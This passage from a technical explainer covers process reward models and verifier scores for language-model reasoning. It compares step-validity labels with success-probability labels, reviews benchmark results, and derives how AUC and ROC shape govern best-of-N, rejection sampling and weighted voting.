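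$$q_t = P(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_t),$$

where $x$ is the question and $s_1,\dots,s_t$ are the steps so far. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* points out, researchers use the name "process reward model" for both kinds of score. A model that estimates $q_t$ is also known as a value model.

The pen problem shows how the two can differ. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each continue two partial solutions eight times, with these invented results.

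| Partial solution | Is the last step valid? | Weak model reaches 7 | Strong model reaches 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60 pens | Yes | 2 of 8 times | 8 of 8 times |
| 5 × 12 = 60 pens, 60 − 18 = 52 pens left | No | 0 of 8 times | 6 of 8 times |

The weak model often leaves out the office pens, so it usually fails even after a valid step. The strong model checks its subtraction and usually recovers from the invalid step. The probability of success therefore depends on which model continues the solution, even though the validity of the step stays the same. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes correctness as an intrinsic property of the step.

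### How researchers label steps

People or a judge model can label a step as valid or invalid, or researchers can sample continuations from the step to estimate how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the first approach correctness-based and the second value-based. In the second approach, a soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and a hard label is "correct" if at least one does.

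Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. If two of them succeed, the 95% interval runs from 3% to 65%. With 16 successes out of 64, the standard error would be 0.05 instead of 0.15, but this would take eight times as much compute.

Hard labels have a different problem. If the true success rate is $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ continuations succeeds is $1-(1-q)^n$.

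| True success rate | Labelled "correct" with 8 continuations | Labelled "correct" with 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 25% | 90% | Almost 100% |

Suppose a model solves a hard problem only 5% of the time, and its first step is valid but brings it no closer to the answer. If we run eight continuations from this step, all of them fail about two times in three, and the step is labeled "wrong". If the step is invalid but the model recovers from it 25% of the time, at least one of the eight succeeds nine times in ten, and the step is labeled "correct". Running more continuations makes valid steps less likely to be labeled "wrong" but invalid steps more likely to be labeled "correct".

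Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tested stricter rules, which required more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct. The stricter the rule, the worse the PRM was at both choosing answers and finding errors. They also tried keeping only the solutions where the continuations and a judge model located the first error at the same step, which were about 40% of 860,000. A PRM trained on these solutions found errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

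The noise-aware method uses the PRM's confidence to correct continuation labels during training. This raised the average F1 for judging steps by up to 27 percentage points, so label errors seem to account for much of the weakness of PRMs trained on continuation labels.

### The same PRMs on two tests

Zhang and colleagues also compared PRMs trained on different labels, using two tests. In best-of-8, the PRM picks one of eight answers to each question. In ProcessBench, a benchmark of maths solutions, it has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none.

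| Source of the labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the three PRMs in opposite orders. The best-of-8 results are within one point of each other, so their order could be due to chance, and all are below the 66.2% of a simple majority vote. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger. But a fourth PRM, trained on 440,000 public solutions with continuation labels, did worst on both tests (64.3% on best-of-8 and 28.9 on ProcessBench), so a PRM that is bad at finding errors isn't necessarily good at choosing answers.

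The continuation labels also seem to have made the PRM more likely to report errors in sound solutions to hard problems. The PRM in the first row reported no error in 91% of sound solutions to GSM8K problems but in only 54% of sound solutions to Omni-MATH problems. For the PRM trained on human labels, the figures were 95% and 86%. We would expect this if the first PRM had learned to give low scores to valid steps when success is unlikely. The PRM trained on public data doesn't fit this explanation. It passed 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, but it located the first error in only 4% of the faulty ones.

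Best-of-N can also make a PRM look better than it is at judging steps. If a solution has a wrong step but the right answer, selecting it counts as a success. A PRM that detects the error and selects another solution may therefore get a worse result than one that misses it. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released found the first error in 56% and 65% of these solutions, while nine other PRMs found it in 1% to 28%.

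Four of the PRMs gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since that step usually contains the answer, a trace score based on the minimum or product depends heavily on the answer in those solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have shifted from scoring the process to scoring the outcome. A PRM trained on continuations may still be working as intended, because its estimate of success should fall sharply when a wrong answer appears. This also helps explain why the last step's score was the best trace score for such PRMs.

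### How often correct answers contain wrong steps

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to check every step in about 1,000 maths solutions generated by Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off.

| | All steps valid | At least one invalid step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong answer | 18 | 591 |

Half of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one invalid step, although only 18% of the steps in those 388 solutions were invalid. In the solutions with wrong answers, half of the steps were valid. Eighteen of the wrong answers had no invalid steps, which suggests that the judge missed some errors or that some solutions stopped too early.

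The share was much lower on the 2025 AIME. Three versions of the same model gave 30 correct answers in total, and only two of the solutions leading to those answers contained an invalid step. With so few solutions, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the problems.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a different criterion. Fourteen models attempted 150 problems and gave 996 correct answers. A judge model compared their steps with a list of necessary intermediate results, and a formula turned its marks into a score from 0 to 10. The score was 3 or lower for 66 of the correct answers (6.6%), which Zheng and colleagues interpret as "lucky guesses".

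That interpretation may be too strong. The formula takes the share of valid steps, multiplies it by 10, and subtracts up to 5 points if the first error comes early and up to 3 if the solution is much longer or shorter than the reference. A five-step solution in which only the first step is wrong can therefore score 8 − 5 = 3. The judge's scores also correlated only 0.64 with human scores. The 50% and the 6.6% are compatible because one wrong step is enough for a solution to count in the first study but often not in the second.

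### What engineering experts found

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic checks with expert judgment. Five models each answered 60 exam-style engineering problems. Three experts read each response, marked every step and the final answer, and judged whether the reasoning as a whole was sound.

The correctness of the answer predicted whether the experts considered the reasoning sound, with an AUC of 0.974. A score could therefore agree almost perfectly with the experts' overall judgment by checking only the answer. The experts still found 178 wrong steps behind correct answers, of which 175 were calculation slips. They apparently didn't consider most of these serious enough to make the reasoning unsound. The same experts marked both the answer and the reasoning, so one judgment could have influenced the other.

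Gull and colleagues then compared three PRMs with the experts' marks for individual steps. The best one had an AUC of 0.825, so it usually scored a valid step above an invalid one. But of the steps it scored below 0.5, only 54% were wrong. In responses with correct answers, only 25% were.

A PRM's flags are less reliable when the final answer is correct, partly because invalid steps are rarer in those solutions. Suppose a PRM flags half of all invalid steps and 5% of valid ones. If one step in ten is invalid, 53% of its flags are right, but if one step in 30 is invalid, only 26% are. No threshold, however strict, reached 80% precision in solutions with correct answers. PRMs are mostly trained on maths problems, so they might do better on maths than they did here.

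Recalculating the arithmetic was much more precise. In correct answers, 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong, though it found only 43% of the wrong steps. Gull and colleagues also ran this check on answers from eleven newer models. It flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model, and an expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags.

Recalculation can't detect a wrong rule if the numbers are right. The hydraulic radius of a channel is its cross-sectional area $A$ divided by its wetted perimeter $P$. In one response, the researchers changed the rule to "R = P / A" but didn't change the calculation, 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 metres. The rule is inverted, but the result and the final answer are still correct.

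The researchers planted 60 conceptual errors of this kind and 60 one-digit calculation errors. The arithmetic check found none of the conceptual errors. Four judge models found 13% to 37% of them, compared with 72% to 87% of the calculation errors. The low number of conceptual errors in correct answers is still encouraging, but the problems were exam-style ones with standard methods, and such errors may be more common in other kinds of problems.

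### Wrong steps that get high scores

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that PRMs give too much credit to steps that are plausible but wrong, which they call overcredit bias. They measured it on PRMBench, a benchmark with validity labels for individual steps. We calculated the AUC in the last column of the table from the accept-or-reject verdicts alone, using the formula for scores with two values.

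| Model | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps accepted | AUC of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 69% | 0.63 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 49% | 0.67 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 26% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 42% | 0.71 |
| PRISM | 87% | 47% | 0.70 |

Qwen-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained, accepts more than two thirds of the invalid steps, while GenPRM-7B rejects almost half of the valid ones. Their verdicts have the same AUC, so much of the difference between them may come from how strict they are. Overcrediting invalid steps is therefore common but not universal, and a stricter threshold can reduce it but also rejects more valid steps.

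Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias to training data in which most steps are valid. In the human-labelled data from Lightman and colleagues, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of complete solutions are. A PRM that learns to label each step separately can do well on such data by accepting almost every step. Qwen-PRM-7B was trained on different data, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't show what caused its bias.

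The PRISM method retrains Qwen-PRM-7B on pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong, so that it learns to score the right step higher. PRISM also treats later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which creates more pairs without new human labels.

PRISM lowered the share of invalid steps accepted from 69% to 47%. Ordinary training on similarly enlarged data lowered it only to 67%, so the comparison within pairs seems to matter. PRISM also had a better trade-off than the original PRM across different thresholds, so it didn't just become stricter. However, a step from later in the solution can be true and still count as wrong in these pairs because it comes too early. PRISM therefore partly learns whether a step belongs at that point, which is slightly different from whether it is valid.

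### Search and auditing

What a score should measure depends on how it will be used. During a search, a developer wants to find a correct final answer, and a valid step that doesn't help reach one is of little use. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) argues that models may even need trivial, repetitive or incorrect steps to find the answer. A score that estimates the probability of reaching a correct answer is therefore better suited to search than one that penalises every error.

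For auditing, a step's validity matters more than the probability of success after it. An engineer who copies the upside-down rule for the hydraulic radius will get wrong results in other calculations, even though this answer was right. The probability of success after that step is close to 1, so even a perfect estimate of it wouldn't warn the engineer. Validity scores are also better for finding the step that needs fixing, because a low probability of success may only mean that the problem is hard.

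Setlur and colleagues propose a third target, progress, which is the change a step causes in the probability of success ($q_t - q_{t-1}$). They illustrate it with beam search, which extends several partial solutions by one step, keeps the extensions with the highest scores and repeats. Suppose the search has two partial solutions, each with three possible next steps, and can keep two of the six extensions.

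| Partial solution | Probability before the step | Probability after the step | Progress | Probability after plus progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

If we keep the two steps with the highest probabilities, we choose 0.70 and 0.55. Both come from the first solution, and the 0.55 step made success less likely. If we add progress to the probability, we keep the best step from each solution. We then accept a slightly lower immediate probability (0.50 instead of 0.55) to explore a second approach that has just improved a lot.

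Progress depends on which model completes the solutions. No step seems to make progress if the model is so strong that it succeeds from almost anywhere, or so weak that it fails from almost anywhere. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend a model of intermediate strength that is different from the one doing the search. In their tests with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, beam search using progress was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, given the same compute. Some of that gain may come from beam search rather than the score.

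Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, propose a similar measure, which they call gain. It is the probability of solving the problem with the partial solution minus the probability of solving it from scratch. For any one model, gain is the sum of the progress made by all the steps so far:

$$q_t - q_0 = (q_1 - q_0) + (q_2 - q_1) + \dots + (q_t - q_{t-1}).$$

Subtracting $q_0$ removes the advantage that partial solutions to easy problems would otherwise have. The researchers average the gain over several small models so that the score depends less on any one model's abilities. They then train a scoring model on pairs of partial solutions to the same problem.

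Beam search with this scoring model reached 73.6% accuracy on MATH problems, using Llama 3.1 8B and 100 initial samples. Accuracy was 53.0% with a model trained to estimate the probability of success and 23.0% with a PRM trained on step labels. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that gain is a better training target than either of the others.

For any one model, $q_0$ is the same for every partial solution to a given problem, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. Beam search only compares partial solutions to the same problem, so the advantage over the success estimates probably comes from other parts of the method, such as training on pairs or using several models. The comparison with the PRM doesn't settle the question either, because the PRM's labels came from Math-Shepherd, a dataset made with continuations, rather than from people judging validity.

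### What each benchmark tests

| Test | What counts as a good result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | The score locates the first wrong step, or finds none in a sound solution | Validity |
| PRMBench | The score separates valid steps from invalid ones | Validity |
| Best-of-N | The chosen answer is correct | Final answer |
| AUC for final answers | Correct attempts score higher than incorrect ones | Final answer |

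If a model predicts well whether final answers are correct, that is some evidence that it also judges steps well, and vice versa, since wrong steps often lead to wrong answers. For example, Zhang and colleagues applied an outcome reward model to each partial solution in ProcessBench, and it achieved an F1 of 38.9, higher than several process reward models.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the change in score from the previous step to judge whether a step is correct. In the pen problem, the strong model's success rate falls from 8 of 8 to 6 of 8 after the wrong subtraction, so a large enough sample of continuations would reveal the error. The method can't detect the upside-down rule if the model still gets the right answer every time. It also needs a threshold for how large a drop counts as an error, and the researchers chose that threshold using the GSM8K part of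 ProcessBench.

The AUC for final answers can't tell us how well a score detects invalid steps. Suppose a score is 1 if all steps are valid and 0 otherwise, according to the judge that Xie and colleagues used. It would accept 194 of the 388 correct answers and 18 of the 609 wrong ones, which gives an AUC of

$$\frac{1 + 194/388 - 18/609}{2} = 0.74.$$

A score based only on whether the final answer is correct would have an AUC of 1. But it would give the same value to all 388 correct answers, including the 194 with an invalid step, so it would be useless for finding those steps.

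Testing for validity requires labelled steps, and it helps to report results separately for attempts with correct answers. In EngTrace, for example, the best PRM's flags were right 54% of the time overall but only 25% of the time when the final answer was correct.

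## How much does accuracy rise when answers are chosen by the score?

If a developer uses a score to choose between two attempts at the same question, we can calculate the rise in accuracy from the AUC. With more than two attempts, the rise also depends on the shape of the ROC curve, so two scores with the same AUC can raise accuracy by very different amounts.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives exact formulas for two ways of choosing an answer by its score. Best-of-N generates $N$ attempts and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling generates attempts one at a time until one scores above a threshold. The formulas apply to a single question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$.

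### Choosing between two attempts

With two attempts, there are three possibilities. Both are correct with probability $p^2$, and then any choice is right. Both are incorrect with probability $(1-p)^2$, and then any choice is wrong. With probability $2p(1-p)$, exactly one is correct, and it has the higher score with a probability equal to the AUC. Best-of-2 therefore has an accuracy of

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,\text{AUC}.$$

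Subtracting $p$ gives the gain over a single attempt:

$$2p(1-p)\left(\text{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a model is right 20% of the time and the AUC is 0.75, choosing the higher-scoring of two attempts raises accuracy from 20% to $0.04 + 0.32 \times 0.75 = 28\%$. The same AUC adds 12.5 percentage points if the model is right half the time, but only 2.4 points if it is right 95% of the time, because both attempts are then usually right.

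### Choosing among many attempts

Scores P and Q from the earlier comparison of summary measures both have an AUC of 0.75. Score P ranks half of the correct attempts at the very top, Score Q ranks half of the incorrect ones at the very bottom, and both leave the rest in random order. Here is the accuracy of best-of-N when $p$ is 20% for P, Q and a perfect score, which always selects a correct attempt if there is one.

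| Attempts | Score P | Score Q | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% | 36% |
| 3 | 35% | 31% | 49% |
| 5 | 48% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 69% | 33% | 89% |
| Limit | 100% | 33% | 100% |

With Score P, one attempt in ten belongs to a top group that contains only correct attempts. Generating more attempts makes it more likely that at least one is in this group, and best-of-N then always picks an attempt from it. Accuracy with $N$ attempts is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9^{N-1}$.

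With Score Q, 40% of all attempts fall in a bottom group where every attempt is incorrect. If at least one of the N attempts is outside this group, best-of-N picks from the remaining 60%, a third of which are correct. More attempts don't help after that, because the score can't separate correct from incorrect attempts within that 60%. Accuracy is therefore $(1 - 0.4^N)/3$.

The general formula uses the whole ROC curve. Let $T(F)$ be the true positive rate at a false positive rate of $F$. Best-of-N goes wrong when an incorrect attempt outscores all the others. Take an incorrect attempt and let $F$ be the share of incorrect attempts that outscore it. Any other attempt scores lower than this one with probability

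$$\psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F)),$$

and all $N-1$ others do so with probability $\psi(F)^{N-1}$. For a random incorrect attempt, $F$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so we average over $F$. Each of the $N$ attempts is incorrect with probability $1-p$, which gives

$$\text{accuracy of best-of-}N = 1 - (1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF.$$

For large $N$, $\psi(F)^{N-1}$ is close to zero except where $F$ is very small. Only the start of the curve then matters. If the curve leaves the origin with slope $\alpha$, the accuracy approaches

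$$\frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + (1-p)}.$$

Selection can multiply the odds of being correct by the slope. Score Q has a slope of 2, which raises odds of 1 to 4 (20%) to 1 to 2 (33%). Reaching 90% from the same odds would require a slope of 36. If some correct attempts score higher than every incorrect one, as with Score P, the curve starts above the origin and the limit on accuracy is 100%.

### Rejection sampling

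The accuracy of rejection sampling is the precision at the chosen threshold, since the procedure returns the first attempt that passes. The average number of attempts, $C$, is one divided by the probability that an attempt passes:

$$C = \frac{1}{T(F)\,p + F(1-p)}.$$

With Score P, rejection sampling that accepts only attempts in the top group needs ten attempts on average and is always right. Best-of-10 is right only 69% of the time, because 35% of the time none of the ten attempts is in the top group. Rejection sampling avoids this by continuing past ten attempts when necessary, and its average stays at ten because it often stops sooner.

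| Average attempts | Score P, best-of-N | Score P, rejection | Score Q, best-of-N | Score Q, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 29% | 28% | 33% |
| 5 | 48% | 56% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 69% | 100% | 33% | 33% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N at the same average compute if the ROC curve is concave. A concave curve's slope never increases from left to right, which means that answers with higher scores are never less likely to be correct. As compute grows, the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit.

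Which score is better also depends on how many attempts we can make. With rejection sampling, Score Q gives higher accuracy than Score P when the average number of attempts is below 2.5. At 1.5 attempts, Score Q reaches 30% and Score P reaches 24%. The threshold is lenient when the average is this low, so it rejects only the lowest-scoring attempts, and Score Q's lowest scores all belong to incorrect attempts. The early gains therefore depend on the top right corner of the curve, and the final accuracy depends on the bottom left corner.

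Rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and the number of attempts it needs varies. With Score P and the strict threshold, it needs more than 20 attempts 12% of the time.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse the same procedure at one fixed threshold and call it "accept-if-correct". Their results imply that it raises accuracy by

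$$p(1-p)\,\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{s},$$

where $s$ is the probability that an attempt passes. They also study a limit on how far the returned answers may stray from what the model normally writes. A strict threshold can violate this limit, so they propose methods that sometimes return an attempt the verifier would reject.

### Tests on GSM8K and MATH

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models. The verifier was a language model that reasoned about an answer and then marked it from 0 to 10. In some tests, they averaged five marks to get a finer scale. Best-of-N chooses at random among the attempts that tie for the top mark, so as N grows, its accuracy approaches the share of top-marked attempts that are correct. For example, if a model is right 20% of the time and the verifier gives 10 out of 10 to 60% of its correct attempts and 10% of its incorrect ones,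 the limit is 60%.

For individual GSM8K questions, they generated 1,000 attempts, estimated the ROC curve and used it to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were close to the simulated results, with errors below one percentage point in one comparison with two verifiers. They used the same 1,000 attempts for the curve and the simulation, so the match confirms the formulas but doesn't show how well a curve from one sample predicts the results on another.

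On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy for up to three attempts, but their accuracy diverged with more attempts. On another question, rejection sampling was consistently more accurate than best-of-N for the same number of attempts, even though one verifier's curve was not fully concave.

They then ran both methods on the full GSM8K test set and 500 MATH problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B scored them. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 attempts, and a problem counted as wrong if none had passed. Rejection sampling was again more accurate with little compute, but best-of-N caught up as the number of attempts grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers did equally well with few attempts but differed clearly with more.

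### Why small tests don't predict large ones

A rare group of high-scoring attempts can have almost no effect on best-of-10 but decide the result of best-of-1,000. Suppose we change Score Q so that 1% of the correct attempts outscore all other attempts. With $p$ at 20%, this change affects one attempt in 500 and raises the AUC by only 0.0025.

| Attempts | Score Q | Score Q with the change |
|---|---|---|
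| 10 | 33% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 91% |

A developer who tested both scores with ten attempts per question would probably see no difference. Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many attempts a test uses, some other score gives nearly the same results up to that point but eventually reaches 100% accuracy, even if its curve is concave. If the curve isn't concave, accuracy can instead fall to zero.

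### One question and one model

These formulas require the ROC curve for one model's attempts at a single question. A curve pooled across questions can be badly misleading. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard question, the pooled AUC was 0.9 and half of all attempts were correct. The best-of-2 formula then gives an accuracy of 70%, but the actual accuracy is 50%, because all attempts at the same question get the same score and so the score can't help choose between them.

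Average accuracy is also a misleading guide to how often several attempts will include a correct one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B averaged 27% accuracy on 128 MATH problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Choosing among ten attempts by score therefore can't raise accuracy above 61%.

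The curve can also change when a different model writes the answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar compared the standard tests with a more thorough set. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this false positive rate rose almost perfectly in line with accuracy.

Reward models showed a similar effect, but it was easier to fix because their thresholds can be adjusted, whereas a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed incorrect answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's answers scored higher overall, whether right or wrong. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only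 9 of the 19 reward models passed the larger model's incorrect answers more often.

The formulas also assume that the attempts are independent, so they don't apply when a model reads and revises its earlier attempts.

### Limited budgets

Many systems generate a fixed number of attempts, discard those that the verifier rejects and pick one of the rest at random. If nothing passes, they return no answer. Iyengar shows that the accuracy is then the precision multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes:

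$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

If a model is right 10% of the time and the verifier uses the earlier threshold, which accepts 80% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones, then 26% of attempts pass and 31% of those are correct. The system's accuracy is 8% with one attempt, 14% with two, 22% with four and 29% with ten. With only one attempt, the verifier lowers accuracy from 10% to 8% because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and the system has nothing else to return.

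Filtering by score also reduced accuracy for a software agent. Iyengar used recorded runs of a 32-billion-parameter agent on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. A language model had estimated the probability that each proposed fix was correct. With one run per issue, accepting only fixes with a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

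To find better settings, Iyengar developed SPLIT, which estimates success rates and verifier errors from a small set of graded attempts, then uses those estimates to plan how to use the budget. For these agents, SPLIT used no verifier with one run, a lenient threshold with two runs, and a stricter one with four or more. Here is how far different methods fell short of the best threshold on new issues, averaged over several run counts.

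| Method | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SPLIT with verifier error rates that vary by issue | 0.33 |
| SPLIT with the same error rates for all issues | 2.36 |
| Always a threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |
| No verifier | 3.58 |

Letting error rates vary made a large difference because the verifier was more lenient on easy issues. Its AUC was 0.79 when pooled across issues and 0.75 within issues, so the pooled figure overstated how well it chose between runs on the same issue.

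With two or more runs, picking the fix with the highest score did better than every threshold tested. Every method in this comparison used all the runs, so the result is compatible with the advantage of rejection sampling, which comes from stopping early. In a simulation based on programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted attempt used 5% to 25% less of the budget, with about the same success rate.

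A developer can also use the budget to check each attempt more times. Extra checks raise the achievable precision only if they lower the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate. Iyengar tested this by taking the majority verdict from nine calls, each to a judge model picked at random from a set of eight.

| | One call | Nine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct MATH answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
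| Incorrect MATH answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |

Both rates rose, but the false positive rate rose by a larger factor, so the extra calls did not help. The judges often missed the same errors, and a third of the incorrect answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, nine calls lowered the false positive rate by a quarter, which raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts per question and 4.8 points with 64. A forecast that used the same judge error rates for every question predicted gains of 3.7 and 10.0 points. With rates measured on individual questions in the graded sample, the forecast was off by at most 0.2 points.

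### Why a perfect ranking can lose a vote

In weighted voting, each attempt votes for its answer with a weight equal to its score, so the result depends on the size of the scores and on how many attempts agree. Neither affects the AUC. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a correct attempt with a score of 2 lost to four identical wrong answers with a score of 1 each, whereas best-of-5 would have picked the correct answer.

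Cubing the scores would reverse the result, even though the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, because the correct attempt would have a weight of 8 against a total of 4 for the others. Giving high scores more relative weight brings voting closer to best-of-N, which ignores agreement between attempts.

We can calculate how high the scores need to be if all incorrect attempts give the same answer. With mean scores of $\mu_1$ for correct attempts and $\mu_0$ for incorrect ones, the correct answer wins a large vote if

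$$p\,\mu_1 > (1-p)\,\mu_0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{\mu_0}{\mu_0 + \mu_1}.$$

With means of 0.88 and 0.60, as in the UNISCALE data, $p$ has to be above 41%, whereas an unweighted vote needs more than 50%. The 41% figure is only an illustration, because those means come from many questions. In both cases, the correct answer can win with a much smaller share if the incorrect attempts give many different answers.

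*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case like Zhou and colleagues' example. On an Omni-MATH problem, only one of 16 solutions was correct. A probe scored it highest, but it lost the weighted vote because no other solution had the same answer.

Such cases can outweigh the benefits of voting. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model generated 64 solutions per problem, weighted voting was less accurate than best-of-N on all five maths benchmarks with PRM scores, and on the two hardest with the probe's scores. An unweighted majority vote, which ignores the scores, was the least accurate method on every benchmark.

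Kim and colleagues instead trained a verifier that uses the model's internal activations to assess all the solutions' final answers together, and learns how much weight to give to agreement among them. On AMC12, a high-school competition, choosing the best of 64 solutions gave the right answer 58.7% of the time with this verifier and 55.2% with the best alternative. The gains were consistent only with about 16 or more solutions.

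### Prefix consistency

When a model redoes the end of its reasoning, a correct attempt is more likely than an incorrect one to reach the same answer again. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) used this to score attempts. They cut each attempt after 75% of its text, had the model write a new ending and checked whether the answer was the same.

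They tested five reasoning models on three maths competitions and on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems. These results are for the science problems. The AUCs compare attempts at the same question and give every question equal weight.

| Model | Correct answers repeated | Incorrect answers repeated | AUC, prefix consistency | AUC, tail confidence | AUC, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
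| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.719 | 0.565 | 0.568 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4% | 14.0% | 0.707 | 0.583 | 0.587 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9% | 24.7% | 0.631 | 0.508 | 0.493 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.620 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4% | 26.0% | 0.652 | 0.349 | 0.469 |

With one new ending, the score for an attempt's answer has only two possible values, so its AUC is one half plus half the difference between the two repetition rates. For GPT-OSS-120B, the AUC is $0.5 + 0.437/2 = 0.719$. Over all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the AUC ranged from 0.537 to 0.801, and in 15 of them it was the highest among the six scores tested. For Ministral3-14B, tail confidence had an AUC below 0.5 on every benchmark, so weighting votes by it would favour the wrong attempts.

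If the two endings give the same answer, that answer gets a weight of 1 in the vote. If they disagree, each answer gets a smaller weight, which was one eighth in the most selective version. The new endings can therefore contribute correct answers that none of the original attempts gave.

Iwase and colleagues prove when this vote succeeds if there are only two possible answers. Disagreements then add the same weight to both sides, so only repeated answers matter. If the model repeats correct answers with probability $r_C$ and incorrect ones with probability $r_W$, the correct answer wins a large vote when

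$$p > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

If GPT-OSS-120B's average rates held for a question of this kind, the model would need to be right only 25% of the time for choosing by score to give the correct answer. Under the same assumption, Nemotron2-9B would need to be right 45% of the time, only slightly less than the 50% required for an ordinary vote.

The researchers also measured how many tokens each method needed to get 99% of the way from the accuracy of a single attempt to the highest accuracy of an ordinary majority vote. Across the 20 combinations, the median reduction in tokens was a factor of 4.6, and the largest was a factor of 21. These figures include the tokens used to write the new endings.

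The token saving depends on more than the AUC. For Nemotron3-30B on the 2025 AIME, prefix consistency had an AUC of 0.682 but needed about 1.4 times as many tokens as an ordinary vote. Single attempts were right 90% of the time and the ordinary vote reached 97%, so better weighting could correct few errors. Ministral3-14B was right only 35% of the time on the same exam. There, prefix consistency had an AUC of 0.756 and reached the target with about a twentieth of the tokens an ordinary vote needed.

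### Which part of the curve to measure

| Use | What determines the accuracy, besides $p$ |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two attempts | The AUC |
| Best of many attempts | The start of the curve, at very low false positive rates |
| Rejecting only the worst attempts | The end of the curve, near the top right corner |
| Accepting attempts above a fixed threshold | One point on the curve |
| Weighted voting | The size of the scores and how the wrong answers are distributed, which the curve doesn't show |

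In every row, the curve or the scores must come from attempts at the same question. As $N$ grows, best-of-N depends on a smaller part of the curve. With Score Q and 64 attempts, 98% of the integral comes from false positive rates below 5%. A partial AUC over low false positive rates is therefore more informative than the full AUC. In the earlier comparison, this partial AUC was much higher for Score P than for Score Q.

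The start of the curve is also the hardest part to measure. With 50 incorrect attempts at a question, we can't distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. Even 1,000 attempts would contain only about two of the rare correct ones that raised Score Q's accuracy from 33% to 91%. A developer who plans to choose among 1,000 attempts therefore needs to test the score on about that many.

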